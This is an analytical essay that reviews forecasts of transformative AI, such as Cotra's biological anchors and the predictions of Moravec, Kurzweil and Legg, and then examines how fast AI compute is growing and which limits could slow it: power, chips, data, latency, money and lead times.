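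Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that matching AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, took 44 times less compute by 2019, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't optimise directly for a goal that nobody has reached. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 1.3-fold and 3-fold a year, and the choice of study accounts for the rest. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet had become easy, with little room left for improvement, while methods at the frontier were improving faster. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

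A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate of algorithmic progress mattered. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. If effective compute grew 2.4-fold a year from there, it would reach the medium-horizon anchor in 2050, which matches Cotra's median. Correcting only algorithmic progress, from 1.3-fold to threefold a year, moves the date to 2035. Using the full 10.7-fold growth moves it to 2031, so algorithmic progress accounts for about 15 of the 19 years.

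Crox found much the same with Davidson's more detailed model, which gives 2030 instead of 2043 with the newer data. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, but the match is weak confirmation because today's forecasters rely on many of the same trends. Sarma and colleagues point out that there are no resolved forecasts of AGI to calibrate such a model against. The threefold figure for algorithmic progress is also one of several estimates that differ widely.

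Six years of 10.7-fold annual growth from 10^23 FLOP gives about 10^29 FLOP in 2026, measured by what the methods of 2020 would have needed. That is above the lifetime anchor of 10^28 and well below the short-horizon anchor of 10^31. Developers have therefore passed the lifetime anchor without producing transformative AI, so it was probably too low, as Cotra suspected.

Alexander goes further and rules out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do tasks that take people hours and still isn't AGI. But this confuses the length of a task with the delay before feedback in training. Developers train language models largely to predict the next word, with almost immediate feedback, and the same models can then complete tasks that take people hours. If anything, this suggests that short-horizon training can teach models to do much longer tasks. Effective compute would reach the level set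 by that anchor in about 2028 if it kept growing at the recent rate.

### Objections to the method

The objection that having enough hardware does not tell researchers how to design the AI has held up well against the early forecasts. Computers with the power Moravec thought necessary are now common, and none can do everything a person does. The objection is weaker against Cotra's forecast, because training is an automated search for a program, and her requirement includes the compute for it. She also allowed researchers two to five years to work out the design. However, her training requirement leaves out the compute for experiments, and a developer may need many failed runs before one succeeds.

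Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thought Cotra's date was too late because he expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the old requirements irrelevant. Alexander judges that no such shift has happened, and that progress since 2020 has come mostly from more compute and steadily better methods. Some critics disagree, pointing to the models since 2024 that do better when they use more inference compute. That change helped AI complete much longer tasks, and nobody could have predicted it from training compute alone. But the new models still depend on large training runs, so they added to the older approach more than they replaced it. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 looked too late, but the new approach he expected hasn't appeared so far.

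A second criticism is that the brain is a poor yardstick. Engineers rarely copy nature, and their products can be much better or worse than the natural version. Cotra relied on a comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who found that human technologies typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts. Babies also start life with abilities that evolution gave them, such as a sense of what faces look like, and an estimate based on a single lifetime leaves out the computing needed to produce those abilities. If AI needs a thousand times more computing than estimated, the date moves back by about eight years if computing grows 2.4-fold a year, and by about three years if it grows 10.7-fold. An estimate based on the brain can therefore be far off on the amount of computing and still give a usable date if growth is fast.

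AI's uneven abilities are a harder problem for using the brain's computing power as a yardstick. Relying on a single estimate suggests that a machine with enough compute will match people at everything at about the same time, but this didn't happen with mathematics and ordinary jobs. The compute needed for labour-replacing AI will depend on the hardest tasks its definition includes.

The anchors span 13 orders of magnitude. Critics find it absurd that the computation done by nematode worms should affect a forecast of AI, and think an average of such numbers has no connection with reality. Alexander replies that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and that the model's date barely changes if one keeps only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. This shows that including the worms had little effect on the date, but also that the forecast rested almost entirely on one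 anchor, while the others made its basis look broader than it was.

*“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, agrees with most of the specific criticisms and defends a more modest use of the method. Evolution produced human intelligence, so its total computing can serve as a rough upper bound on the requirement. In the simplified calculation above, developers reach that bound in 2067 at 2.4-fold growth and in 2037 at 10.7-fold growth. The bound isn't completely secure, because Cotra counted only the computing done by nervous systems and not the computing needed to simulate the world in which the animals evolved. The dates also depend on growth continuing for long enough, as the blogger nostalgebraist objected. If computing power grows without limit, it will eventually pass any requirement, so the forecast depends mostly on the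 assumption about growth.

### How the forecasts have fared

The table compares the main predictions with the situation in December 2026.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 instructions per second in a cheap computer | 2020s | Roughly on time |
| Moravec | Machines match people at everything | About 2050 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 | About 2020 | Late |
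| Kurzweil | A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Legg | A supercomputer at 10^18 FLOP per second | 2020 | Two years late |
| Legg | Human-level AI | Most likely 2025, mean 2028 | Not yet |
| Cotra | Transformative AI | Median about 2050 | Open, but probably too late |

Both verdicts on cheap hardware are estimates. According to Legg, a PC with two high-end graphics cards could perform about 10^13 FLOP per second in 2009, a tenth of Moravec's requirement. Even if price-performance had doubled only every four years since then, such a PC would have reached 10^14 by about 2023. Kurzweil's figure was 2,000 times what the 2009 PC could perform. At the recent rate of improvement in price-performance, 1.49-fold a year, such a PC would reach it in about 2028. Both comparisons favour the hardware, because a PC with two such cards cost more than $1,000 and graphics cards reach these speeds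 only on certain kinds of calculation.

Legg's supercomputer forecast was also close. In 2022, the US supercomputer Frontier became the first machine to pass 10^18 FLOP per second on the standard test. In 2011 Legg had also predicted that by the end of 2019 there would be an impressive "proto-AGI", a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind introduced Gato in 2022, a single network that could hold a simple conversation, describe pictures, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It could not process sound, but was otherwise close to what Legg described.

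It is too early to tell whether his forecast of human-level AI was right. The log-normal curve put the chance of it arriving by the end of 2026 at slightly less than 50%. Excluding the years that have already passed from the curve moves the median to about 2031, which is at the early end of his current range for full AGI, as reported by The Decoder.

Moravec also predicted the order in which machines would catch up with people, and did so more accurately than many later experts. He compared human abilities to a landscape slowly being flooded by rising water. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands and had flooded long ago. Chess and proving theorems were in the foothills, while movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the highest peaks. Machines solved hard mathematics before they could wire houses, as Moravec's landscape would suggest, whereas the researchers surveyed in 2023 had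 expected the reverse.

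## Measuring how fast computing for AI is growing

The growth rate of computing for AI depends on what is measured. The raw speed of a chip rises by about a fifth each year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew more than fourfold in the past year. The table lists the main trends as of late 2026, and its last column shows how long each would take to close a thousandfold gap, calculated with the waiting-time formula.

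| What grows | Factor per year | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on one piece of silicon | About 1.2 | Nearly 4 years | 38 years |
| Compute per dollar of AI chips | 1.3 to 1.5 | 21 to 32 months | 17 to 26 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| Computing power of all AI chips in use | 3 (in 2025) | 8 months | 6.3 years |
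| Largest single data centre | 3.3 | 7 months | 5.8 years |
| Compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic | 3 and 4 | 8 and 6 months | 6.3 and 5 years |
| Training compute of notable models | 4.3 | 6 months | 4.7 years |
| Inference capacity for AI agents | 4.6 (past year) | 5 months | 4.5 years |

### Chips

Whether Moore's law still holds depends on what counts as one chip. By Nvidia's published specifications, its A100 of 2020 has 54 billion transistors and its H100 of 2022 has 80 billion, each on a single piece of silicon. The B200 of 2024 has 208 billion, but on two pieces joined together. If the B200 counts as one chip, the number of transistors per chip has doubled about every two years, as Moore's law predicts, but the number per piece of silicon took nearly four years to double. The second figure matters more for forecasting, because a manufacturer that needs two pieces of silicon for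 each chip must pay for both.

A larger sample than these three chips gives a similar rate. Epoch AI found in its hardware database that the raw number of operations a chip performs per second rises by around 20% a year. Chips used for AI have improved faster than that because designers also added tensor cores, circuits specialised for the multiplications that neural networks need, and let chips work with less precise numbers, which take less time to multiply.

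Price-performance reflects both these gains and the price of the chips. The 1.49-fold yearly growth mentioned earlier is at the high end of the estimates, while Epoch AI's hardware database gives 30% a year for leading AI chips. Estimated prices in Epoch AI's data on chip sales support the lower figure. An H100 costs about $25,000, and a B200 costs about $37,000 and does 2.5 times as many calculations per second. A dollar spent on a B200 therefore buys 1.7 times as much compute. The first sales of the two chips were a little over two years apart, so the improvement is about 27% a year. The newer B300 costs $43,000 and is no faster than the B200 at the 8-bit arithmetic that Epoch AI counts, so it provides less compute per dollar by this measure, but it has more memory, which matters a great deal for running models.

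To produce each piece of text, a chip has to fetch a model's parameters from memory, and it often spends more time on this than on calculating. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore compares chips by their memory and their communication with other chips as well as by FLOP per second. Measured this way, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Capacity for agentic inference helps determine how many AI workers could run at once. The 4.6-fold figure covers only one year, though, and would differ for other kinds of workload.

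### Budgets, chips in use and data centres

Company accounts are the most direct evidence on spending. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's overview *AI scaling*. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, while OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year from a higher starting point. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

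Budgets in the wider industry have grown much more slowly. According to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That is a little over 1.5-fold growth a year. AI developers can grow faster than the companies that supply them as long as they take a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, so they still had room to increase their share.

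Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note some evidence that growth has slowed further within that period, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant. It may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

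Researchers use satellite images, permits and company announcements to estimate how much electricity a data centre can use, then work out how many chips that electricity could run. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents. By May 2026, Meta's Prometheus had reached 760,000. The trend is based on only about ten record-holders, each with an uncertain size and opening date. When Epoch AI varied these inputs at random in 1,000 simulations, the middle 90% of results ran from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

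The record for the largest site also rises in steps. Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and no other site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. Two sites with about 3.5 million each should then open within a few months. The record may therefore show no growth over the past year if measured in mid-2027, but may have tripled if measured six months later.

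The owner of a very large site can divide it among many customers and projects instead of devoting it to one very large training run. A developer can also link several sites for one run, though this is still uncommon.

### Training runs

If a developer has published a model's parameter count and the number of tokens (small pieces of text) it was trained on, outsiders can estimate its training compute by multiplying the two numbers and then multiplying by six. They use six because training takes about six arithmetic operations, or FLOP, per parameter for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

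If the developer has published neither, they start from the hardware. According to widely repeated reports that OpenAI hasn't confirmed, GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 A100 chips for about 95 days. An A100 can perform 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second, but chips in large runs spend much of their time waiting for data, and the reports suggest these ran at about a third of their top speed. The total is 25,000 × 3.1 × 10^14 × 8.2 million seconds × 1/3, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. An error in any of the four numbers changes the result by the same proportion.

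Our World in Data reports that training compute has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010 across the notable models in Epoch AI's database. About half of these 1,102 models have no compute figure. The fivefold rate for leading language models covers the years since 2020, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The two rates are compatible because they cover different models and periods.

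### Why spending mattered more than Moore's law

The cost of a training run depends on the number of chips, the hours they run, and the price per hour. The 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs therefore reflects longer runs as well as more chips. Training took five to six days for AlexNet in 2012 and about 95 days for GPT-4 ten years later, a 17-fold increase, or about 1.3-fold a year. Dividing 3.5 by 1.3 leaves 2.7-fold yearly growth in hourly spending on hardware.

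| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More hardware at a time | 2.7 | 60% |
| Longer runs | 1.3 | 16% |
| More compute per dollar | 1.49 | 24% |
| All three multiplied | 5.2 | 100% |

Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total growth. The factor for longer runs comes from only two models and is the roughest estimate of the three. If runs had lengthened 1.2-fold a year, more hardware would account for 65% of the growth and longer runs for 11%, but together they would still account for about three quarters.

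Other data show a similar split between higher spending and cheaper computing. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that performance doubled every nine months while hardware cost doubled every year. A dollar therefore bought about 1.26 times as much performance as it had a year earlier, and higher spending accounted for three quarters of the growth. By March 2025, the leading system, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and had cost $7 billion.

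OpenAI's disclosures allow another check, using electricity instead of money. Its computing fleet could draw about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, a 9.5-fold increase. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in the same period. More efficient chips therefore contributed a factor of only 1.8, and the rest came from running far more chips.

Moore's law accounts for an even smaller share of the growth in training compute than rising compute per dollar, which accounts for 24%. Moore's law would explain about 11% if smaller transistors produced all of the 20% yearly rise in raw chip speed and chips never became more expensive.

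The history before 2010 supports the same conclusion. Training compute then doubled about every 21 months, as Human Progress reports, which is close to the pace of Moore's law. After 2010 it doubled roughly every six months, although chips weren't improving three times as fast. Growth sped up because deep learning began to work, which gave companies a reason to pay for larger training runs. They could raise their budgets quickly because they started low. Even in 2019 the largest run cost only about $1 million, and a large technology company could afford to spend a thousand times that. A second thousandfold increase would be much harder to afford, so whether growth can continue depends partly on how much of it came from spending.

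### An example: from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate of any model in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The yearly growth factor between two models is:

growth per year = (later compute / earlier compute)^(1 / years between them)

The compute used in the largest known training run grew 47-fold, from 2 × 10^25 to 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, between releases 3.5 years apart. This is about threefold a year, well below the long-run rate of 4.3-fold a year. At the long-run rate, compute would have grown 165-fold, to 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra is about ten months behind that trend.

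Two models are weak evidence that growth in AI computing has slowed by a third. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is half the true figure, the growth rate was 3.7-fold a year, and if it is double, the rate was 2.5-fold. An error that large is quite possible because the developer has published neither the model's size nor the length of its training run.

The measured growth rate depends just as much on which models are compared. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The largest known training run grew fourfold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, close to the long-run trend, but only about 1.7-fold a year from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 100 million times as much training compute as AlexNet had 11 years earlier, which is growth of 5.3-fold a year. Depending on the pair, a forecaster could report almost any rate from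 1.7-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

Missing figures make the problem worse. Many of the models without an estimate are the newest leading ones. The seven models at the top of the list all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, and none from Anthropic, whose compute spending has grown fastest. If one of Anthropic's models used more compute than GPT-6 Astra, the record in the database is too low and the apparent slowdown is partly due to missing data.

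Developers are also using a growing share of their compute for reinforcement learning and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Outsiders rarely know how many attempts a developer ran, so the compute used for this part of training is harder to estimate than the compute used for learning from text. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

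OpenAI probably had enough chips for a much larger run. At the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and half of them running at a third of their top speed could complete GPT-6 Astra's estimated training in less than six weeks. The chips are spread over several sites, which makes a single run harder, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI chose to use most of its compute for other things. The threefold growth is therefore some evidence that the largest training runs have grown more slowly since 2023. It is much weaker evidence about computing for AI as a whole, because OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

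### Common errors

Forecasters often confuse the stock of AI chips, which is all the chips in use, with the flow, which is the chips sold in a given period, such as a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the global stock tripled, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. Suppose the stock at the end of 2025 was 20 million H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's count of all sales up to then. About 13 million of them would have been new that year. If sales then stayed at 13 million a year, the stock would still grow by 65% in 2026. A forecaster who looked only at the stock might not notice that sales had stopped growing.

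A trend's description can also confuse total computing capacity with sales of new chips. Epoch AI has described "total available computing capacity" as growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but fitted that trend to the chips sold each quarter. When growth is steady for many years, capacity and sales end up growing at the same rate, so the confusion doesn't affect the estimated growth rate. It matters after a surge like the one in 2023, because capacity keeps growing faster than sales for some time after sales growth slows.

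Comparing chip speeds measured in different number formats can overstate growth. Chips can represent numbers with 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. At 8 bits, a B200 is eight times as fast as an A100, but comparing the B200's 8-bit speed with the A100's 16-bit speed makes the improvement look 16-fold. Some manufacturers also advertise speeds that assume a chip can skip half of the multiplications, which doubles the figure again. Switching to smaller formats brings gains when models still learn well with less precise numbers. But developers can switch from 16 bits to 8 only once, so forecasters shouldn't assume the resulting jump will recur every few years.

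The starting year can change an estimate of growth by more than the stated margin of error suggests. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3-fold yearly growth in chip sales since 2022 had a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Its later estimate, which starts in 2024, is 2.5-fold, below that interval. The later estimate is lower mainly because it leaves out 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. The interval measured how closely sales followed a single exponential trend, so it didn't account for a change in the trend.

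Growth rates measured over very short periods are even less reliable. Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in a year. If the number of chips sold had to grow a thousandfold, that would take 5.8 years at the growth rate since 2022 and 7.5 years at the rate since 2024. A forecaster who prefers the earlier date needs a reason to expect another year of growth like 2023.

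## Judging whether the growth can continue

To judge how long growth can last, a forecaster lists the inputs that could run short, estimates how much of each will be available, and works out the largest training run each would allow. Epoch AI did this in 2024 for four possible limits: electric power, chip making, training data, and latency (the unavoidable delays inside a training run).

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

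Epoch AI estimated the supply of each input from the plans of chip makers and electricity companies and from industry forecasts. It assumed a training run could last two to nine months and that one developer could obtain 10–40% of the available power or chips for it.

| Limit | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
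| Power at linked sites across the US | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Not a supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by the end of 2030. It expected power to be the first limit and chips the second. A run needs enough power, chips and data, and the low end of the range for each is below 2 × 10^29 FLOP, so a shortfall in any one of them could prove the forecast wrong. Epoch AI used "feasible" to mean only that someone could do the run, and it didn't analyse in any depth whether anyone would pay for it.

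The forecast is roughly on course so far. Training compute would have to grow about 3.3-fold a year to get from GPT-4 in March 2023 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP at the end of 2030, and the largest known run has grown about threefold a year. GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so reaching that level on time would take a further 213-fold increase in a little over four years, or about 3.5-fold a year. Developers would reach it in mid-2031 if compute grew threefold a year, or in 2036 at the 1.7-fold yearly pace since Grok 4.

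Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, is more ambitious, projecting that the largest models of 2030 will take 1,000 times as much compute to train as the largest of 2025, on clusters of chips costing about $200 billion. Starting from Grok 4, that means 5 × 10^29 FLOP, and reaching it by 2030 now requires training compute to grow 4.3-fold a year. Epoch AI found no single compelling reason for growth to stop before then. It thought the most likely causes of a change in this growth were investors losing confidence, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a new way of making AI, such as automated research.

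### Electric power

Epoch AI's 2024 calculation starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 needs up to 1,700 watts, counting cooling and other equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation as Llama 3.1. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama 3.1's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

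Hardly any power station could supply that alone. The Grand Coulee Dam, the largest in the United States, has a capacity of 6.8 gigawatts, and the most recent stations above 3 gigawatts took around five years to build. Sharing existing stations can also cause disputes. When Amazon sought 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities objected that the arrangement would let Amazon avoid paying its share of grid costs.

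Developers can get around the problem by linking data centres in different regions or by paying for new gas or solar plants, which take three to five years from the decision to build. Epoch AI expected the power infrastructure for a large training run to cost about 40% as much as the chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the electricity too.

Power has grown faster than the 2024 study projected. Its central estimate for 2030 was that all American AI data centres would have 30 gigawatts, and that one developer could use about 8 of those for a single training run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that AI data centres worldwide had reached around 30 gigawatts by January 2026, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the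 end of 2026, and OpenAI's internal plans are for at least 10 in 2027. Plans can slip, and the companies will use much of this power to serve customers, but electricity now looks unlikely to be the first limit. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel expects the United States to add 20 gigawatts a year without a crisis and thinks chips and memory will run short before power does.

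### Chips and memory

In an AI chip, high-bandwidth memory holds the model's parameters close to the processor, and advanced packaging joins the two so that data can pass between them quickly. In 2024, Epoch AI found that shortages of this memory and packaging were limiting chip production. Manufacturers planned to expand both, so Epoch's central estimate was still that 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for a single training run in 2030, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

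By the same ratio, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 22 million H100-equivalents, which would finish it in about five months at a third of their top speed. Manufacturers had sold slightly fewer AI chips than that in total by the end of 2025, but sales wouldn't have to keep growing until 2030 to supply the run. If sales rise 2.5-fold in 2026, from about 13 million H100-equivalents to 33 million, then stay flat, and the old chips keep working, the world would have about 180 million by the end of 2030. One developer would need an eighth of them.

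Chips are already scarce, however. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand still exceeded supply in November 2026, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% in the early months of the year. For renters, that rise cancels roughly a year of improvement in price-performance. The shortage makes growth more expensive and affects which companies can grow, but manufacturers are still delivering far more computing power each year than the year before.

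### Training data

Larger models need more data to make good use of their size. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens for each parameter. Since training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token,

training compute = 6 × (tokens / 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

This roughly reproduces the range in Epoch AI's study. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as were used to train Llama 3.1. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains 500 trillion words of unique text and will grow by half by 2030. A word is a little more than one token on average, so the run would use most of the text on the web, including low-quality text.

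Developers can train on the same text several times, and Epoch AI thought that images, audio and video could triple the supply of data. They can also use compute to generate data. Reinforcement learning requires problems and a way to check the model's answers, but much less human writing. *AI in 2030* treats this as the main reason data won't stop the growth of compute.

This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of software. Most paid work is more like handling a complaint, where no program can check whether a manager did as well as possible. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to limit what larger training runs achieve in work that programs can't check than to limit the size of the runs.

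Some evidence already suggests that returns from larger training runs can disappoint. In late 2024, according to the news site Transformer, reports spread that companies were no longer gaining enough from ever larger runs on text. OpenAI's large GPT-4.5 model, released in February 2025, seemed to confirm this. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believed that OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than a rival from Anthropic. If the largest runs grow more slowly in the next few years, it may be because developers see better uses for their chips, such as inference.

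### Latency and the length of runs

A developer can't shorten training indefinitely by adding chips. In each training step, a batch of data passes forward through the model's layers and then back. The layers must run in order, so a step has a minimum duration. Developers can reduce the number of steps by putting more data in each batch, but beyond a critical size the extra data improves the model little, and larger models need more steps. Epoch AI calculated that the resulting limit on the size of a training run is at least 3 × 10^30 FLOP, or 15 times the size it considered feasible for 2030.

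Training may become less efficient sooner. Longterm Wiki's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* summarises another Epoch AI paper, which estimates that current chips spend more time moving data than calculating once a training run exceeds about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. If training compute grows 3.5-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra, developers will reach that threshold in early 2029. Newer chips with faster connections should have raised it by then, and runs above it would still be possible, though more expensive.

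The length of training runs is a tighter constraint. Runs have been getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, somewhat faster than the comparison of AlexNet with GPT-4 suggested. At that pace they would last a full year by around 2029, with a 90% range of 2026 to 2036. Few developers would want much longer runs, because a two-year run produces a model built on two-year-old methods. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. That is barely enough to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, unless developers start adding chips faster.

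### Money

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated that a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, the 6 gigawatts needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost $300 billion. The Information argues that capital is becoming the main bottleneck, and that building all the data centres the world may want by 2030 could cost about $7 trillion.

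Anthropic's recent borrowing is a useful test of whether lenders will fund continued growth. In November 2025 the company announced $50 billion of construction, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Lenders committed about $15.2 billion for five data centres and $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and their equipment, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. The other $4.5 billion of chip debt has no guarantee and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate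 limit.

However, the guarantees could also spread trouble quickly from one company to its suppliers. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose a large customer and have to pay Anthropic's lenders at the same time. The cloud companies leading the construction will probably also have to borrow more if their capital spending keeps growing fast, because it already consumes most of their operating profits, according to Epoch AI.

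Much also depends on further revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue had passed $47 billion a year by May 2026, but Josh You considers the pace of early 2026, when revenue tripled in a single quarter, almost certainly unsustainable. The company's compute spending was close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter. If it kept growing fourfold annually, it would reach about $160 billion a year by late 2027, more than three times the revenue rate of May 2026. Anthropic's finance chief, Rao, has said that small changes in weekly or monthly growth lead to very different outcomes one to two years later, which is about how far ahead a company has to order its computing (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

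A lack of funding wasn't limiting growth in late 2026, but it could stop growth faster than any physical limit. Lenders can change their minds within weeks, while a shortage of electrical transformers or memory slows construction over years.

Over a longer period, the size of the economy limits this growth. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, according to an estimate in You's Epoch AI article on frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their combined share would rise from 20% to about 80% in five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry.

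If a dollar buys 1.3 to 1.5 times as much compute each year, quadrupling the industry's output of computing power every year would require spending to roughly triple every year. Even 2.7-fold annual growth from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to about $20 trillion in 2030, close to a fifth of today's world output. Spending can't outgrow the economy at such rates for long, and when it stops, improving price-performance becomes the main source of growth in new computing power. The slowdown would be gradual, because companies that spend the same amount every year still add new chips to the ones they have. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum discussion, includes a similar forecast that training compute will keep growing fairly quickly until 2029–2031, when the largest training systems will use 5 gigawatts and cost at least $50 billion a year.

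A much more productive AI could change this, since several trillion dollars a year would be a reasonable price for AI that could do a large part of the world's paid work. But continued growth in compute would then depend on first getting something close to labour-replacing AI, so a forecaster can't assume that growth when arguing that labour-replacing AI will arrive.

### Lead times

Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that growth will slow even if the money is available, because larger projects take longer. They estimated the lead time for each scale of investment.

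| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Pay for a major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Pay for a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

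On average, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the lead time. Edelman and Ho also expected investors to pay for one tenfold expansion and wait to see whether it made money before considering the next. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. That trend leads to a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but longer lead times push the date to about 2035. Since $1 trillion is only 1.8 orders of magnitude above $15 billion, one extra year per tenfold increase would by itself cause a delay of less than two years. The delay reaches five years because investors wait for the results of each round before funding the next, so the delays accumulate.

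Investors have been much less patient than this. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, and Anthropic's lenders committed their money well before the data centres could earn anything. Some projects have also gone faster than the table suggests. For example, xAI built the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Edelman and Ho conceded that the extra delay for each tenfold increase could be half as long as they had estimated.

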